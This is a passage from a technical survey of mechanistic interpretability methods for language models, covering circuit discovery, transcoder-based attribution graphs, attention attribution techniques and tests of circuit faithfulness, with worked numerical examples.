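A circuit for one task may include routes that serve other purposes. When a model continues "Harry" with "Potter", it may be repeating an earlier phrase, responding to the topic of the text, or relying on how often "Potter" follows "Harry". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these influences in *Skill Path*. They use ACDC to find circuits for three versions of each text: the original, one that keeps the background but doesn't call for the skill being studied, and one that contains only the last token. They attribute a path to the skill if it often appears in the original's circuit but not in the other two.

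To treat paths through MLPs separately, they split an MLP's output into its response to each input alone and a compensation term:

$$\text{mlp}(a + x) = \text{mlp}(a) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{compensation}$$

If a neuron outputs 3 when it receives only 3, 0 when it receives only −2, and 1 when it receives both, the compensation is 1 − (3 + 0) = −2. The equation always holds because the compensation is defined as the joint output minus the sum of the separate outputs. The compensation depends on both inputs, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

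Chen and colleagues compared the paths for induction with those for a simpler skill, copying information from the previous token. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74 percent also occurred in the previous-token paths. The overlap was 19 percent for the ordinary ACDC circuits. This fits the idea that induction contains the simpler skill.

The removal experiment is less convincing. In GPT-2 small, removing the paths for a skill left at most 8 percent of the original predictions intact, while removing 500 random paths left 18 to 30 percent. However, removing the paths for any skill had nearly the same effect on the samples for every other skill, so the test does not show that the paths are specific to their skills. The random paths are also a weak control, because the skill paths were chosen for appearing in many samples and the random ones were not.

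### When path patching is worth its cost

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, by Oh and Demberg (2026), shows what path patching adds to a test of positions. They gave models stories in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The story then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what Box R contains. A model could update the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could leave them unchanged and work out which original box to look up when it reads the question.

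Oh and Demberg first patched residual stream vectors at each position in Gemma-2-9B. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly after the swap and at the last position. Information about the sock moved from its first mention in the story to the last position. This result supports the second explanation and did not require path patching.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to study how the lookup works. Working backward from the output, they tested whether earlier heads supplied the values or the queries of later ones. They found a chain in which some heads carry information about the swap and others use it to direct the final heads to the sock. After pruning, 38 of the model's 672 heads achieved 89 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. In a separate test, they gave one group of heads the attention pattern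 from a story with the boxes in reverse order. This raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, as expected if these heads determine which box the model looks up.

Blocking attention between positions is enough to find which tokens the answer depends on, when the model reads them, or whether their information passes through a relay token. It takes one run per window and prompt, and it needs no corrupted prompt. Path patching is worth the extra work for finding which heads are involved, and whether a head affects the output directly or changes what a later head copies or where it attends. In a model with 672 heads, each stage of the search can take more than 1,300 runs per prompt pair.

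Running tests that need less computation first considerably reduces the total computation. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by activation patching before measuring what passes between pairs of heads. Attention knockout can narrow the search further, since a head is unlikely to carry information from the subject to "by" in layers where blocking that connection has no effect. However, blocking may also have no effect if a duplicate route carries the same information, so the search should include a few heads from outside the critical layers as a check.

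## Following features and explaining where attention goes

An edge between two heads shows that one affects the other, but not what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues needed specially written prompts to learn what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Tracing features can show this more directly. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents a recognisable property, such as a connection with Texas. If we know which features are active at each position and how they affect one another, the edges between features also show what information the model passes on.

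### How a transcoder turns activations into features

Single neurons make poor features, because many respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using many more units than the MLP has, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units each respond to one recognisable thing.

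Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(x^{\ell}\,W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the layer's input vector, $a^{\ell}$ contains the layer's feature activations, and $\hat m^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output $m^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features.

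The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens whose scores it raises. These labels can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues tested arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples.

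### How an attribution graph links the features

Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction preserved the top prediction on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction. They also fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original activations and logits exactly, but only for that prompt.

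The attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input embeddings, the most likely output tokens and the added differences, called error nodes. An error node can affect later features, but it has no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show where its contribution came from.

With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, the direct effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

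$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ the vector it writes in layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's position to the target's. It combines all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, and leaves out routes through other MLPs.

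Suppose a feature at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and writes (0.5, 0) per unit of activation in one layer. A head at the last position gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6 and copies the first coordinate into the second, which the target feature multiplies by 2. The edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 2.4$. If the target's other incoming edges are 1.0 and −0.4, its total input is 3.0, and it is active if its threshold is below that.

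Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 percent. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a graph to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In one chain, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that raise the score of "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, including "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that skips the Texas step.

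Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and took the California features from that version. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for two-step recall than reading the intermediate entity from a vector, because changing the entity changed the answer as expected.

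Some effects in these experiments don't test the graph, because the intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer must therefore agree with the graph's direct edges. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which can make the interventions look more effective than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

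Another graph supports Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of factual recall. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for "plays" and "sport" promote several sports, while features for Jordan promote basketball and lower the score of football. Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group of features.

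### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixing the attention weights has the same limitation here as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The graph shows what the heads copied, but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so the interventions could not reveal the influences missing from the graph.

Sometimes the missing part is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not how the earlier "Aunt" directed attention there. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter before "1945", but does not show why the model read from that option instead of the other two.

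### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it can also be split into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the vectors at both positions with sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream itself instead of an MLP's output. If the reading position has features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the source has features $g_n$ with activations $b_n$, then

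$$\text{score} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} a_m b_n\, f_m W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} g_n^{\mathsf T} + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

(apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$). The following invented values show how a head at the second "Aunt" might score "Sally". The bias is a part of the query that does not depend on the prompt.

| Query side | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle | Key side: any first name |
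|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The score is 7.3. Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name would reduce it to 1.0, leaving only a general tendency to attend to names.

A second calculation connects this score to the attribution graph. For an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, Kamath and colleagues measure each head's contribution as

$$\text{loading}_h = A_{ts}^{h}\; a_s a_t\; v_s W_V^{h} W_O^{h} v_t^{\mathsf T}$$

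where $A_{ts}^{h}$ is the attention weight between the two positions, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. This is practical because the autoencoders describe the residual stream after every layer, so an edge can pass through only one attention layer. Between transcoder features many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially. The disadvantage is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only close to the prompt for which they computed it.

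For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues inhibited the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in the keys of selected heads. When the inhibition was strong enough, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze attention in the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that self-repair had hidden part of the effect.

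For the question about the war, the heads' keys included a feature that marks correct answers. Experiments that inhibited this feature at "1945" and added it to another option supported the proposed mechanism. The method could not fully explain how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the information that came from other positions.

The method also revealed an unexpected way that the model answers questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, while others do so when they conflict. The model does not seem to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow in the heads' queries made the first group attend less to "banana" and the second group attend more, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same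 heads distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one.

A large score does not guarantee a large attention weight, because the softmax also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate contributions to those scores too, but finding the contributions that matter still takes manual inspection.

### Finding the signals behind an attention weight

ACC++ accounts for the competition between positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* from the method that Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC++ needs only one forward pass, with no corrupted prompt or trained replacement.

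The starting point is the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix:

$$W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the reading position with a direction $v_k$ at the source. The size of $\sigma_k$ determines how strongly the two interact. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ takes these steps:

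1. Split the residual stream at the reading position into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each direction $u_k$. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the highest-scoring candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.
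5. Do the same on the source side with the directions $v_k$, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that supplied the signals.

Using the weight after the softmax excludes irrelevant signals, such as one that adds 2 to the score of every source and so leaves all the weights unchanged. The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head can read and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. With $k = 2.5$ and 16 tokens, the threshold is about 0.16. Franco and colleagues chose the range for $k$ from the distribution of weights in their datasets and acknowledge that it is a heuristic.

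On the John and Mary task, the average circuit for one prompt had 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 under the original method. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. A language model then described each signal based on texts that activated it strongly. A model acting as judge matched the description to such texts significantly more often than to random ones for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. This test is lenient because even a vague description can do better than chance.

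Franco and colleagues tested the signals by removing or strengthening them. These interventions changed task performance more than the same interventions on random signals did, although they hardly changed the direction or length of the residual stream vectors.

On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ identified an MLP in layer 17 whose output makes a head in layer 18 attend from "is" to "Dallas". That head then carries "Austin" to the last position. Franco and colleagues describe no separate step for Texas. This does not conflict with the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models differ and ACC++ could miss an intermediate step in the MLPs, as it does not trace what led an MLP to write a signal.

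#### One task, several circuits

Because ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits within a task. They used prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, kept those the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by how many edges and signal directions they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of small families according to the wording. The same name mover head in GPT-2 small received very different signals in the two families. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. When the right name came first, the head relied on more general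 cues about repeated or parallel structure. A circuit averaged over both orders would include the head but not show this difference.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared many components, but the signals partly depended on the language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance, though this is based on only six language pairs.

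### Contrastive covariances

Sometimes researchers already suspect that a particular property guides attention and want to find where the queries and keys encode it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare each query $q$ with two kinds of keys. The key $k^+$ matches the query in the chosen property, while $k^-$ does not. Everything else stays the same. They then average the products over many examples and subtract:

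$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\mathsf T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\mathsf T}\big]$$

Suppose the property $z$ is equally often 1 and −1, the query is $(z, 1)$, the matching key is $(z, 1)$ and the other key is $(-z, 1)$. The two averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

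The second coordinate cancels because it is the same in both keys, leaving only the direction that encodes $z$. For more complex properties, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the relevant directions for the queries and keys, and shows how many there are.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained to find the item that matched a query in two hidden properties. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that encoded both properties moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less. The method recovered the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When the head had too few dimensions, it encoded the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

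They also found such directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including some for the category, such as fruit, that a head selects from a list. The method can find only properties the researcher chose in advance, and the model may divide the same information differently.

### Training a model to use fewer edges

All these methods try to explain attention as the model learned it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead train an existing model further so that there are fewer edges to explain. They multiply each attention weight by a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1. The probability of an open gate depends on the query and key, so different prompts can use different edges. Training solves

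$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\ell, i, j} \mathbb{E}\big[g_{ij}^{\ell}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\tau$ is a target close to the original loss. The penalty on open gates becomes stronger while the loss stays below the target and weaker when it rises above it.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
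| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. OLMo's increase of 0.04 means it gives the actual next token about 4 percent less probability on average. OLMo also largely kept its performance on a set of benchmarks. With so few edges left, an average head in GPT-2 doesn't read from any position for most tokens.

Draye and colleagues then measured how many components they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the logit difference. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across the John and Mary task and three others, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

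The training also made attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 percent of the connection from the features for "large" to the answer "small". In the original model, it took more than forty heads to account for the same share. The queries of the five heads depended mainly on features for the quoted word's punctuation, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large".

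These smaller circuits explain the retrained model, but the original may use different routes, since models with similar loss can perform different computations. The method is therefore more useful for building a model that researchers can inspect than for explaining one already in use.

### Errors in the replacement model

Attribution graphs raise a similar concern, because the transcoder may omit part of the original computation or reach the same result in another way. Omissions show up as error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what caused the model to refuse.

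Transcoders can also compute something differently from the original model, which is harder to notice. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer that write to many later layers. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the graph describes a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

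Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer, so a long chain of features needs more direct testing than a single edge between nearby layers.

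The main reply to the objection is that researchers can test a graph's predictions in the original model, as they did by replacing Texas with California. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. For each prompt, they built one graph tracing Gemma-2-2B's next token and another tracing the score of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. Removing features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the predicted token in 92 to 100 percent of cases but hardly affected the probe. Removing features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens.

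General damage would not produce such selective effects. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features lowered the truthfulness score by less than a third and changed the predicted token in 25 percent of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score. The experiments also do not show that the individual edges between features are correct, because they test features in groups.

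Tests on selected prompts also cannot show how often the graphs work. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

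## Judging whether the routes found are the model's own

Interventions in the original model can confirm parts of an attribution graph, but they do not show that the whole graph describes how the model works. The same doubt applies to circuits found with path patching, ACDC or gradient scores, which may omit routes the model uses or consist mostly of components that every task needs. Researchers have developed separate tests for each of these faults.

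### Six tests of a circuit

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $m$ a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference. The symbol $\setminus$ means that the experimenter ablates whatever follows it.

| Test | What to calculate | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\dfrac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$ | Close to 1 |
| Completeness | $\lvert m(C\setminus K)-m(M\setminus K)\rvert$ for many subsets $K$ of the circuit | Close to 0 |
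| Minimality | $\lvert m(C)-m(C\setminus e)\rvert$ for each edge $e$ of the circuit | Larger than for a useless edge |
| Necessity | $\dfrac{\text{acc}(M\setminus R)-\text{acc}(M\setminus C)}{\text{acc}(M)}$ | Clearly above 0 |
| Consistency | Average of $\dfrac{\lvert S\cap C_i\rvert}{\lvert C_i\rvert}$ over prompts $i$ | Close to 1 |
| Specificity | $\Delta_{\text{own}}-\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ | Clearly above 0 |

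In the first row, $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. The last three tests come from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). In the necessity test, acc is accuracy and $R$ is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLPs. In the consistency test, $C_i$ is the circuit for a single prompt, and $S$ contains the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. In the specificity test, $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, and $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss from ablating the circuits of other tasks.

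Suppose a model answers "Apple" whenever an early MLP and at least one of two later heads, A and B, are working. Every other task also needs the MLP but neither head.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Necessary | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLP, A and B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A and B | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first circuit gives the right answer on its own, but it is incomplete. If we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers through B. The second circuit includes both routes and therefore fails the simple minimality test, since removing either head alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing each component after removing others, which requires searching many combinations. The third circuit is specific to the task but cannot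 work without the MLP.

Suppose a search finds the MLP and A on 60 percent of prompts, and the MLP and B on the rest. Only the MLP and A appear on at least half of the prompts, so the consistency is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The score is below 1 even though the model computes the answer the same way every time.

### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentences about John and Mary kept 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this test with small changes to the method. The original test ablated the outputs of whole heads. Ablating individual edges instead gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100 percent when the test also took into account the token positions in the circuit, which is the version that best matches the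 original hypothesis. Replacing outputs with values from corrupted prompts generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives $2.5/2.5$, or 100 percent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

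*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and only 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The Pythia circuit favored the right answer much more strongly than the full model did.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program, so its algorithm is known. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries information about token positions. Setting that edge to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt preserves it, because the positions are the same in both prompts. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under the first ablation but not under the second. Three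 automatic search methods had seemed unable to recover the known circuit fully, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search.

There is often no single right way to ablate. With zero ablation, the circuit for John and Mary has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that part intact outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to select the right name. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports what it ablated, at which positions and with which replacement values.

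### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87 percent does not show whether a random circuit would do as well, or how much of the circuit is superfluous. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such questions into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. They allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points from one half.
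- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the intact model's score across prompts.
- **Minimality.** They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. Repeating this shows how much a presumably useless edge matters. Each real edge should matter more than 90 percent of these.

Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed the second and third, and one for completing descriptions of Python functions passed only the third. The GPT-2 small circuits for the John and Mary task and the greater-than task passed none. About 20 percent of the edges in the John and Mary circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful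 than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary.

A poor circuit can pass the first two tests if there are too few prompts, because a circuit fails them only when the data show a significant deviation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. On both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the circuit's values with corrupted ones hurt performance more than replacing the entire model's values. This did not happen with zero ablation. One possible reason is that a fully corrupted model processes only the other prompt, while a partly corrupted one has to combine two contradictory prompts.

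### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* makes search methods comparable by fixing the prompts, their corrupted versions and the measure. Its circuit track has four tasks: the John and Mary sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The four main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark combines their faithfulness $f$ into two scores:

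$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's edges in circuit $C_k$. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher the more strongly the circuits favour the right answer. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is zero only if circuits of every size match the model. If $f$ is 0.5 for half of the sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1 but CMD is 0.5.

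*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the edge scores of four methods, which raised CPR on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43. On average, these circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, presumably because they omit components that weaken this preference. They can't be faithful, since an average $f$ of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The method's CMD of 0.03 on the same task must therefore come from different circuits.

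A second team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training prompts. Their method had very low CMD scores on several tasks, including 0.01 on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5, where EAP-IG had already reached 0.02. But no method was best for every task and model. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the new method scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of simple edge attribution patching.

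MIB also includes a model that its developers trained to contain a known circuit, so it can test whether a method finds the right edges. EAP-IG ranked a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it 71 percent of the time. A simpler gradient method that uses average values did so 78 percent of the time, although its CMD in GPT-2 small was far worse (0.29 compared with 0.03). The ranking and CMD scores come from different models, and another variant of EAP-IG did well on both. Still, the results suggest that a method can be better at reproducing a model's behaviour without being better at finding the edges that produce it.

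### Components that recur across prompts and tasks

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt and whether it is specific to one task, neither of which MIB tests. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary sentences, colour questions, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10 percent of the model's heads and MLPs, then did the same for individual MLP neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts.

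| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG found mostly the same heads and MLPs across prompts, but ablating a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits shared few neurons across prompts, but removing the recurring ones usually hurt their own task far more than other tasks. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

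Components that were found consistently were also not always necessary. The heads and MLPs for Boolean logic recurred reliably, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set. In the John and Mary task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The choice of units may explain part of the low specificity. In the two Gemma models, whole MLPs made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the EAP-IG circuits, and removing that many MLPs would probably damage any task. Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani found that removing the components unique to the addition circuit eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

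The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared on average 23 percent of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. So when two studies find different circuits, their methods may be the reason.

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation of the overlap: training may lead models to build reusable operations, such as retrieving a word from the context, which could help them generalise. The shared components would then be real mechanisms worth studying in their own right. The evidence so far does not establish this. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and one was a head that acts as an attention sink. The other two heads attended to relevant words in every task, which fits the idea of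 reusable operations better. Ablation cannot distinguish reusable operations from general support, because removing either would damage every task. A more informative test would be to patch specific content into a shared head on several tasks and check whether the answers change as expected.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each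 model, with new prompts every time, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 percent of the edges that appeared in either one, compared with 39 percent for two circuits from the same band. This difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models, and could suggest that a model has separate routes for rare and common words.

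To test this, they started with a core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found only for one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions, while random edges added one point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band itself. The edges that seemed specific to one band were therefore useful for all of them. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of three searches. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked just as well, restoring at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in all but the smallest model.

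Swapping internal vectors supported this conclusion. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, the four larger models gave the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time. Swaps within a band worked equally well.

The extracted circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92 percent accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, edges again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

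#### Keeping only the selected edges

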